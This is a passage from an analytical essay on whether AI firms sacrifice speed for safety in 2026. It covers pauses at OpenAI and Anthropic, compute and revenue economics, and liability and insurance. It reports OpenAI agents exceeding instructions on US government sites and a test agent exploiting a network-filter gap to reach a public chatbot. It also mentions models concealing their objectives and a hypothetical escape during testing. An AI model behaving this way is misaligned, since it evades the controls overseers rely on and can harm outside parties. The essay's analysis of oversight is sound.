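Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, is probably the clearest case of a company giving up sales for safety. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports a defence of Anthropic's record by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic first had models of this class in February 2026, but offered them only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks and made them generally available. Amodei wrote that the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

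A rough check supports this. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits. By that measure the lead lasted about eight months, and Anthropic kept the models off the general market for about half of that time. The comparison covers only one skill and comes from Anthropic itself. Amodei was also answering a critic, which gave him reason to choose flattering examples. The lost revenue is harder to check than the dates, and a reputation for having a model too powerful to sell may have won Anthropic some customers later.

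Withholding Mythos made misuse by outsiders less likely. It did less to slow the race between companies, because a company can use a model in its own research long before customers can buy it. Delaying training affects the pace of that race more directly.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

In early August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model still in development, had "critical" cyber capabilities (Constantin, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, 2026). Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which requires safeguards for such a model during development as well as at release. The company paused some internal work on Astra and delayed its wider release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026).

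OpenAI's statement of 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, gives the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra as the company's two reasons for slowing down. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. The pause lasted two weeks and applied to the models OpenAI planned to release next. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, while smaller runs and evaluations continued. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company moved resources towards safety as well.

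OpenAI paused training again on 25 September, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes the company as saying that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again in future.

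北京商报 describes a different trigger. On 20 September, an agent assigned to look up information in a closed test environment found a gap in the network filter and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and it reached staff three minutes later. The company stopped training, evaluation and any use of the new models with software tools, and decided to abandon the affected training run and start again. ChatGPT remained available to customers and worked normally.

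These pauses show that a leading company will stop valuable work during a close race. Abandoning a run means losing the computing time already used on it, and the August pause suggests that a threshold written into a policy can change what a company does. But OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop, since another break-in could have brought lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers. Companies in the race models guard against harm to themselves, so we would expect them to pause after an embarrassing incident. Such a pause is weaker evidence of how the company would treat a danger that hadn't yet embarrassed it.

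### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

Anthropic's announcement of 30 November is more informative on this point, because the company said no incident had prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the chief executive argued for slowing AI development and listed steps Anthropic had already taken. The main one was to move the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large body of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei says the time is mainly for protecting the model's weights better against theft and improving alignment. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

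Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the programs that detect attempted misuse, and had limited how widely its own staff could use one model during further testing. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes both passages but treats these steps and the pretraining delay as a single decision, although they affect different models. The six-week delay applies to a model that Anthropic hasn't begun to train, so customers may not notice it for a long time.

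Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap were three months, six weeks would be nearly half of it. The delay looks smaller compared with how fast the technology is moving. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company working at double its old pace that made no progress for six weeks would still get through about 1.8 times as much over the full year as before.

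Smaller-scale research continues during the six-week delay, and Amodei expects it to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors weren't alarmed, though other news may have contributed to the rise.

One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a sham pause would be a serious deception and that an employee would probably expose it. The first reader's doubt is reasonable, because a delay only slows a company down if it would otherwise have started sooner, and outsiders can't see the original schedule. Amodei says the run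 had been due to start in November. Anthropic's internal plans and its use of computing power would show whether the chips were left idle, used for safety research or used for other capability work.

### Fourteen days alone, sixty for everybody

After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the wait as experimental. Amodei, the CEO, presents it as a first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Rojas reports that he recommends legislation requiring every company to wait more than 60 days.

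Anthropic has therefore chosen less than a quarter of the delay it recommends for everyone. The race models predict this sort of gap between what a company does alone and what it would accept as a common rule. The gap could also exist because Anthropic wants to try a short wait before asking for a long one, or because Amodei named a high figure expecting legislators to bargain it down. Still, companies rarely publish both numbers, and these differ in the direction the models predict.

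If a company finishes a new frontier model every six months, a 14-day wait covers about 8 percent of the time between models, and a 60-day wait covers about a third. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model. The wait also gives the company a chance to discover that the new model is misaligned before it helps shape its successor.

### Staff, spending and ratings

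Anthropic says that in recent months it moved dozens of technical employees to alignment and security from the teams that make its models more capable, and that it is now moving more than 100 others. The new posts are in alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. 北京商报 separately reported in September that about 150 product engineers had moved to security and reliability work. These figures may overlap, so they can't simply be added together. Judging the size of the shift also requires knowing how many people remain on capability research. Moving 100 people would be a major change if they came from a staff of 400 but not from one of 4,000, especially when AI systems do a growing share of the work.

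Computing power may be a better measure, because both safety and capability research need it. In July 2023, OpenAI publicly promised a fifth of the computing power it had already secured to a new team working on the control of very capable AI, to be used over four years. In May 2024, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the team had never received anything close to that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. OpenAI had broken up the team that month. The shortfall became public only because former staff and others talked to a reporter.

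A company that delays a model for safety reasons has a strong incentive to tell customers, recruits and legislators, but companies rarely announce that a team skipped a test or that a researcher didn't get enough chips. The public record therefore probably overstates restraint compared with cuts to safety work. There is also some bias in the other direction, because people who leave a company unhappy are more likely to talk to journalists than those who think its testing is adequate.

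Release dates are easy to collect but are weak evidence about safety. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5 in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, just before it announced the delay. Some releases are smaller or cheaper versions of existing models, so frequent releases don't necessarily mean large gains in capability. A long gap between releases could be due to careful testing, a failed training run or a shortage of chips.

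The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, gave both Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ overall in its AI Safety Index of December 2025. No company got better than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI that surpasses people. The ratings draw heavily on what companies publish or tell the institute, so a company can improve its grade by disclosing more without changing its practices. They also predate the pauses and policy changes of 2026.

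### Would a company without rivals do more?

Even perfect records of testing, staff and spending wouldn't show how much of the neglect is due to competition. A company with no rivals might also hurry, because it wanted revenue sooner or because its managers thought the danger was small. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) gives several reasons for AI companies to spend too little on safety research, and a race for market share is only one of them. Safety research has high upfront costs, and much of the benefit goes to other companies that copy the results. Founders of young companies also tend to be overconfident. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business and argues for mandatory insurance, but the point about copying follows from ordinary economics, because a company that pays for research and gets only part of the benefit will turn down projects that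 would be worthwhile for the industry as a whole.

Amodei sees the same copying as an advantage. He describes a "race to the top" in which other companies adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes and match practices that attract good recruits. Both claims can be true, because research that spreads easily does more good per dollar but gives any one company less reason to pay for it. Amodei also concedes that Anthropic influences others most when it leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

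The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad bargain. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic draws other companies into two races at once, one towards better safety practices and one towards AI far more capable than people, and that even the best practices are still badly inadequate. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that in some cases outside pressure left it little choice. If this is right, a list of the decisions that set Anthropic back could be accurate and still omit its largest effect on risk, which is how much sooner its rivals build dangerous models because it is competing with them.

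Outsiders with access to a company's internal records could settle some of the smaller questions. Anthropic has brought in METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators with what it calls "employee-like access". Amodei (2026) proposed the arrangement in September in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where the evaluators' job includes reporting incidents and checking that the company keeps its safety commitments. They could find out whether a delayed training run had been ready to start, or how many planned tests a team dropped before a launch. They would need permission to publish such findings, even embarrassing ones. To compare companies fairly, they would also need similar access at Anthropic's rivals.

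## How revenue and investment change the pace of development

When a company sells access to an AI model, it earns money and gives investors a reason to provide more. It can spend that money on chips to build a stronger model, and sell that too. The faster the company repeats this cycle, the less time there is for safety research. But a release can also slow work on the next model, because it takes up chips needed for development.

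### From sales to stronger models

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022 started the loop on a large scale. According to the research group Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, the users and revenue that followed set off an investment boom, and the chipmaker Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023. By May 2026, the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, the chip Epoch AI uses as its unit.

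OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which pay for the data centres. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) gave a forecast of nearly $700 billion in capital spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026, which still wasn't enough to meet demand. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put actual capital spending in the first quarter at $156.1 billion, up 11 percent from the previous quarter.

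Anthropic's customers now pay for much of its computing power. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, about 12 times as much as a year earlier, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. It spent nearly $10 billion of that on computing power and infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that this spending is growing fourfold each year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

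Investors had put $141 billion into Anthropic by October, and the company still had $131 billion of it (Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). At the third-quarter rate of spending, that cash would pay for more than three years of computing power without any customers. If spending kept quadrupling every year, the cash would last about 15 months. Anthropic then raised another $81.3 billion in a record public share sale in November (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Investors can therefore keep a company going for a while without sales, but not at the industry's current rate of growth.

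More chips lead to better models partly by allowing larger training runs, but mostly by allowing more experiments. Epoch AI found that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing power for research in 2024, and that only 9.6 percent of it went to the final training runs of its released models. A company that delays its next big training run, as Anthropic did in November, can still keep most of its research chips busy. Extra chips also bring diminishing returns. Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles the speed of that research, though nobody has measured this well.

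### Contracts that make slowing down expensive

Developers order chips years before they know how many customers they will have. By November, Anthropic had commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. About $214 billion of this is conditional or comes with a right to terminate, and some payments run to 2045 (Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments*, 2026). The remaining commitments, about $681 billion, are roughly ten times what Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate.

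Anthropic has committed to spending billions of dollars on compute, but its customers have not made similar commitments. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay by usage, and many of them can cut back or leave with little notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026). Anthropic told investors that it "must grow [its] customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. It also warned that if it misses some payments, it could default on other agreements and lose access to chips, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

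A company that rented chips month by month could cut its costs when it slowed development. With long contracts, its bills would stay the same even though its revenue might fall. It could still earn money to pay them by using the chips to sell its existing models instead of training stronger ones, as companies do on the slow path in Gan's model. This works only if customers don't leave for something better, and they are much more likely to stay if a limit binds every developer than if one company slows down alone.

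Even a limit that applied to all the leading companies might not protect their sales if it exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight model trails the leading closed models by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. If that gap is typical and the leading companies made no progress for a year, customers would have a cheaper product of about the same quality.

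Companies could also rent out chips they no longer need, if their contracts allow it. SpaceX already rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. With demand so high, a developer that slowed down might recover much of its money this way. But its most likely customers are its rivals, who could use the chips to develop AI faster.

### Pressure from shareholders

Anthropic began trading on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). A valuation that high depends on investors expecting a lot of growth. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) argues that companies going public have to keep offering better models to justify their price. Mills also cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of more than $7 trillion in spending on AI over five years.

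Outside shareholders have little direct power over Anthropic. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance their financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares, a trust with no financial stake in the company chooses most of the board. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters.

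Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quotes law professor Stavros Gadinis on why a company's legal structure matters. When Elon Musk offered far more for Twitter than its directors' advisers thought it was worth, the directors' duty to shareholders required them to sell, whatever they thought of Musk as an owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to refuse. But Ortutay also reports that experts think Anthropic has wide leeway in judging whether it benefits society, so its structure allows restraint but doesn't require it.

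Shareholders can still sell, and a falling share price hurts a company that needs money and staff, because it makes raising money more expensive and pay in shares less attractive. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its six-week training delay, so investors evidently tolerate a short pause, but how they would react to a year-long one is not yet known.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere about the dangers of commercial racing but points out that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". This is a fair comment on his priorities, but it doesn't show that staying private would have made anyone safer, because investors could have put the same money into a rival.

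### What Anthropic told investors about safety and speed

Anthropic's October filing includes more than 90 pages of risk factors, the warnings that US companies must give before selling shares. Anthropic says that its success depends on developing the best frontier models, and that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. It also says that its models increasingly carry out its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce flaws into its successors. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's statements that models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

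In an amendment a week later, Anthropic said it might "imminently" meet its definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Rijo says meeting it would trigger extra safety rules. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. If that is right, Anthropic's business plan depends on the same acceleration that calls for more caution under its safety policy.

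Mowshowitz also concluded that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. This was slightly too strong, because a month later Anthropic delayed a training run on its own, though by only six weeks.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that Anthropic listed its position on AI safety among the risks in its IPO filing, warning that this position could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

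Companies write risk factors partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, which encourages them to list every danger they can think of, so we can't treat the warnings as estimates of likelihood. They are better evidence that Anthropic's management sees a conflict between commercial success and safety, and that people who bought the shares were told about it.

### How developers divide their chips

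Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, four times as many as a year earlier. During 2025, OpenAI used roughly half its computing power for customers and half for research and training. Research had a larger share in 2024.

OpenAI's researchers still gained from this growth. Even if they had used every chip the company had at the end of 2024, half of its chips a year later would have given them more than twice as much computing power.

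Anthropic divides its spending differently. In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research, or about 20 and 80 percent. These figures may understate how much computing power goes to customers because, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains, cloud companies also run Anthropic's models for customers on chips that Anthropic may be unable to move to research. Taken at face value, the figures imply that Anthropic would gain only about a quarter more computing power for research if it stopped serving customers. Under Gan's assumption about diminishing returns, its research would then go about 12 percent faster. If OpenAI had stopped serving customers in 2025, its computing power for research would have doubled and its research would have gone about 40 percent faster.

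To compare the short-run and long-run effects, suppose two companies each start with 1.7 million chips. One sells its models, uses half its chips to serve customers, and quadruples its total every year, as OpenAI did in 2025. The other sells nothing and uses every chip for research, but without revenue it can only double its total each year, a rate invented for this example.

| Chips available for research | Company that sells its models | Company that sells nothing |
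|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.85 million | 1.7 million |
| After one year | 3.4 million | 3.4 million |
| After two years | 13.6 million | 6.8 million |

Selling a product slows research for the first year and speeds it up after that. The company with customers takes about 19 months to catch up with the company without them in total computing power used since the start. If investors were more patient and let the company without customers triple its chips each year, the company with customers would need 29 months just to match its rival's research chips. If investors financed both equally, it would never catch up. The long-run effect of deployment on the speed of research therefore depends on how much money investors would withhold from a company with no product.

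A company that wants more chips for safety research can take them from customers or from capability research. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) compares the two choices. Taking chips from customers reduces sales but doesn't delay new capabilities. Taking them from capability research slows progress, though customers notice nothing at first. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, went further and told Mills that leading companies shouldn't use any of their computing power to improve models. They could follow that advice and still sell AI.

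### Could holding models back make progress more sudden?

Some people who favour steady deployment think a pause would make AI development more dangerous later. OpenAI made an early version of this argument in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023). Many people at the company thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and then improve gradually, partly because less unused computing power would have built up by then.

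The argument is that chip factories keep running while developers hold back, so a developer that resumes after a long pause has far more computing power than when it stopped and can move quickly from one level of capability to the next. Researchers get less time to study each model before its successor arrives, and governments and businesses may go from a weak system to a very strong one with little experience of anything in between. If one company or state breaks the pause, it has a large stock of chips to use while everyone else is still waiting. If developers instead build and release models steadily, each advance uses roughly the computing power available at the time, and people can adjust to it before the next.

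In Gan's equations, computing power doubles every six months whatever the companies do, and the takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed. If every company stopped capability research for a year just before takeoff, they would resume with four times the computing power and finish the takeoff period in about 11 months. The year's pause would therefore delay the most advanced AI by only about five months.

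The pause would still lower the risk in Gan's model, because safety knowledge would keep growing in the meantime.

The main objection is that deployment pays for the chips. ChatGPT's success financed much of the computing power that now makes a sudden jump possible, so it is odd to present releases as a way to stop chips from accumulating. If the chip supply stopped growing during the pause in the example, the takeoff would again last 18 months and the full year of delay would remain. If the supply only doubled during that year, the delay would be about eight months.

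The argument for steady deployment is stronger now than it was in 2023, because developers have already signed contracts for years of chip deliveries. A pause that began now wouldn't cancel most of those chips, though it could discourage new orders. Epoch AI estimates that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year and supply only three- to fourfold, so companies would probably use the chips to run existing models. The danger would come if they moved a large share of the chips to research all at once when the pause ended. A limit that rose in stages could prevent that, but it would have to restrict the speed of research or the total computing power it uses. Capping research's share of the chips is less effective, because the total number of chips keeps growing. In Gan's model, cutting that share from 50 to 25 percent lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 months to about 22,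 and by the end research is running at about 90 percent of full speed.

If companies delay releases but keep training, unused chips do not accumulate, but the public may still face a sudden change. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. At that rate, a company that withheld a finished model for a year could then use it to run several times as many agents as it could have at the start, and the people dealing with those agents would have had no practice with earlier versions.

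## Whether customers, courts and insurers pay for safety

Sales give a company money to develop AI faster, but they also make it depend on its customers. If customers leave when a model fails, or if courts and insurers make the company pay for the damage, safety work becomes profitable. How much this protects people depends on who suffers from a fault and how soon anyone notices it.

### Which faults cost a company money

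Markets are good at punishing faults that are frequent, visible and harmful to the buyer. Chatbots sometimes "hallucinate", or present invented claims as fact. Trout argues that a company that solved this problem would gain a large advantage, because unreliable answers discourage banks and other cautious customers. Developers can also act quickly when users complain, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o.

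Customers find it harder to punish developers for rare faults. Suppose one model has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster each year and another has almost none. In 99 years out of 100, customers would see no difference between them, so the safer developer would struggle to charge more. People who never bought the product can't take their business elsewhere if it harms them. The examples below come from Trout's classification of accidents.

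| | Harm to customers | Harm to other people |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A chatbot gives bad advice. Customers notice and can switch. | A model reproduces copyrighted text. The owners can sue. |
| Large and rare | A coding agent introduces a bug that shuts down a major technology platform. Customers would object, but only afterwards. | A model escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes. The victims had no say, and may not get full compensation. |

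Competition can improve the kinds of safety that buyers can judge. Trout cites economic models in which companies selling similar products compete for customers by improving safety, sometimes spending more on it than it is worth to society. The concern about competition applies mostly to the bottom right of the table.

### Why the usual incentives may be weaker for AI

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield all worked at OpenAI when they wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). In most industries, they say, a company invests in safety because unsafe products lose sales and damage its reputation, victims can sue, and regulators can impose penalties. In theory, sales alone could be enough incentive if the company and its customers both knew how dangerous the product was, customers preferred safer products, and nobody else got hurt.

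Askell and colleagues doubt that these conditions hold for AI. Customers can't inspect a complex model, and even its developer may not understand it well. Waiting to see what goes wrong is a poor strategy if the first serious failure could be irreversible. Lawsuits work badly when the harm is spread thinly over many people, when nobody can tell which company caused it, or when the victims haven't been born yet. Regulators often lack the technical knowledge they need, and companies can move to another country to avoid regulation.

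Customers know more about everyday reliability now than they did in 2019, because independent testers publish comparisons of models, but they have much less information about rare dangers. Investors are better informed, thanks to filings such as Anthropic's. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) objects that the company told investors a great deal about risks to them and little about risks to everyone else, and proposes a second disclosure document for the public.

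Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot from reaching the market early, don't abandon safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, lawsuits and customers already make those companies bear much of the cost of failures. If so, competition is most dangerous where these incentives are weak. They add that being first isn't always an advantage, because a later company can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Where that is true of AI, companies have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed.

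Askell and colleagues assume in their analysis that companies care only about profit, though they don't believe this is true. Managers and employees also care about what their products do to people, and Askell and colleagues expect this to make companies more cautious. Managers, employees and their families could also be among the victims of a catastrophe.

### The race to the top

Amodei thinks Anthropic can strengthen these incentives for the whole industry. He says that many recruits join because of some responsible practice at Anthropic, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

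This is plausible, because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers and losing one is expensive. But Amodei is describing his own company's influence, so independent evidence would be more convincing. The dates of the first safety policies provide some. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework three months later. However, the UK government had asked leading developers to publish safety policies before its AI summit that November, so the order of publication doesn't prove that OpenAI copied Anthropic.

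The same difficulty applies to Anthropic's use of outside evaluators. Amodei notes that the White House accord recommended similar steps for the industry, so other companies that now adopt them may be responding to the government. A clearer test would use a practice that no government had requested, with records of when each company adopted it and whether that company had recently lost recruits over the issue.

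Companies can copy weaker rules as well as stronger ones, and OpenAI's framework already allows for this. Recruits and journalists can reward only what they can see, so they tend to favour published policies over internal precautions.

Investors may value a company's caution less than recruits do. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that more safety testing could affect its competitive position. Mowshowitz thinks the filing played down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If that's right, a reputation for caution helps Anthropic recruit, but the company has reason to mention it less when selling shares.

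### The most a company can lose

Lawsuits have cost AI companies large sums when the victims were easy to identify. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which its insurance did not fully cover, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). But investors valued the company at a thousand times the settlement in November 2026.

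Liability gives a company only a limited incentive to prevent harm, because the company can't pay more than it has. Take the earlier example of a company worth $1 trillion and a catastrophe costing $100 trillion. A precaution that lowers the chance of the catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $100 billion to society but at most $1 billion to the company. If the precaution costs $5 billion, a company that considers only its own money would turn it down, even though it is worth 20 times its price to society. A stricter court wouldn't change this, because the calculation already assumes that the company loses everything. The same company could pay in full for a $20 billion accident, so liability would give it about the right incentive to prevent one, provided that victims could prove what had happened.

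Economists call a company "judgment-proof" when it has too little money to compensate its victims. Trout concluded, to his surprise, that this isn't the main problem in the AI industry, at least for claims of around $20 billion. In 2025 he thought a sudden claim of that size could bankrupt several AI startups, though Anthropic might be able to raise the money. Anthropic's cash would now cover such a claim several times over. Trout also doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in reserve. He thinks they are more worried about losing the race.

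### What insurance could add

An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can charge careless companies more, inspect them, or refuse to cover them until they improve. But insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else will pay for the damage. This effect is called moral hazard. Trout's paper is mainly about when insurers' efforts to prevent accidents outweigh moral hazard.

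Higher premiums can't close the gap in the $100 trillion example. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Reducing the chance of the catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would save an insurer with that limit an expected $20 million. Even if the insurer passed all of that on to the company, the company's gain would rise only from $1 billion to $1.02 billion.

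Premiums make more difference to small companies. A startup worth $2 billion that could cause a $20 billion accident has a financial reason to ignore nine tenths of the damage, because it could escape those losses through bankruptcy. An insurer responsible for the full amount would have to consider all of it. The startup wouldn't voluntarily pay to insure losses it could escape, so a law would have to require the insurance.

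For the largest developers, Trout puts more hope in the conditions insurers attach to their policies. Accurate premiums alone would leave racing companies with the same choice between speed and safety. But an insurer doesn't care which client wins the race, so it can demand the same minimum precautions from all of them. It could also pay for safety research that no single developer wants to fund because competitors would copy it.

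Trout proposes a law requiring the few most advanced developers to carry a minimum of about $2 billion of insurance for specified catastrophic risks. Developers couldn't use subsidiaries to insure themselves, and insurers couldn't exclude dangers such as the failure of critical infrastructure. Ideally, the developers would jointly own the insurer, so each would have a financial reason to watch the others.

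Insurers told Trout that even a policy of a few hundred million dollars might cost 6 to 10 percent of its limit each year. At 10 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, or about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. That wouldn't slow the company down much, so nearly all the benefit would have to come from the insurer's rules and its willingness to refuse cover to a company that broke them.

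The US nuclear industry is Trout's main precedent. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, plant owners realised that one careless operator could ruin all their reputations. They set up a body to inspect plants, and their jointly owned insurer now uses the inspection findings to set premiums. Trout regards this as an unusually successful case of an industry regulating itself. But the owners had liability insurance before the accident, and only the accident made them cooperate. They also faced a federal regulator that could revoke their licences. And most of them were utilities serving separate regions, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and have more to lose by showing each other their work.

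### What insurers are doing now

Without such a law, many insurers are moving away from covering AI risks. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes how insurers were preparing in July 2026 to exclude these risks. By November, the exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its own insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for harm from AI incidents.

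Insurers have understandable reasons for this. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) gives criteria for an insurable risk, including that losses happen by chance, that someone can estimate their probability and size, and that the worst case is limited. A catastrophe caused by a new kind of AI system fails at least the last two. Trout finds that insurers have priced some rare disasters fairly well once they recognised them as possible, but suffered ruinous losses from disasters they hadn't considered, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001.

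Insurance is most useful against accidents, and only up to a certain size. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that private insurers could cover a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions of dollars, but that larger ones are nearly uninsurable. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that insurers will struggle with criminal misuse, as they have with cybercrime. After an AI takeover, there might be nobody left to make or pay a claim.

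Better insurance could even increase risk by encouraging businesses to use AI more widely. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) wants the US government to help build an insurance market that speeds up AI adoption. Businesses insured against routine AI mistakes would probably use AI for more tasks, some of which could contribute to a catastrophe that their policies exclude. Whether this made people safer overall would depend on the precautions insurers required.

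### Safe enough to sell

Making a system safe enough to sell may take much less work than making it safe against catastrophe. Customers need a model to behave well in the situations where they use it. Preventing a takeover also requires the model to behave well in a situation that has never occurred, where it could seize power and get away with it. Developers can't safely set up a real test of this. They may instead have to study the model's internal workings, or train models to have dangerous tendencies in order to learn how to detect them. A customer whose model already works has little reason to pay for this research.

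Security raises a similar problem. A company that sells AI must keep out ordinary criminals or lose its customers. Protecting a model's weights from a foreign intelligence service is much harder, and most customers wouldn't notice the difference. The extra protection mainly benefits everyone who could suffer if a hostile state stole the model.

The reply is that much safety work also makes products better. A model that misunderstands or ignores instructions is both a bad product and a danger. Developers train models on people's ratings of their answers partly to make the models more useful, and the same training teaches them to refuse some harmful requests. The overlap may grow as customers give AI agents access to their bank accounts and internal systems, because those customers will want agents that don't exceed their instructions.

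Trout accepts that safety and product quality are hard to separate, but thinks they overlap much less for catastrophic risks. Companies readily refine methods that already work, but have less reason to look for entirely new ways of building AI, such as designs that engineers could mathematically prove safe, because this research may take years and produce nothing they can sell. In a survey Trout cites, 70 percent of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Fewer chose the strongest answer when the question listed biased AI among its examples, which Trout takes as a sign that work on catastrophic risks is particularly neglected. The change in wording is weak evidence for that conclusion, and the survey measured opinions rather than spending.

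### The Boeing 737 MAX

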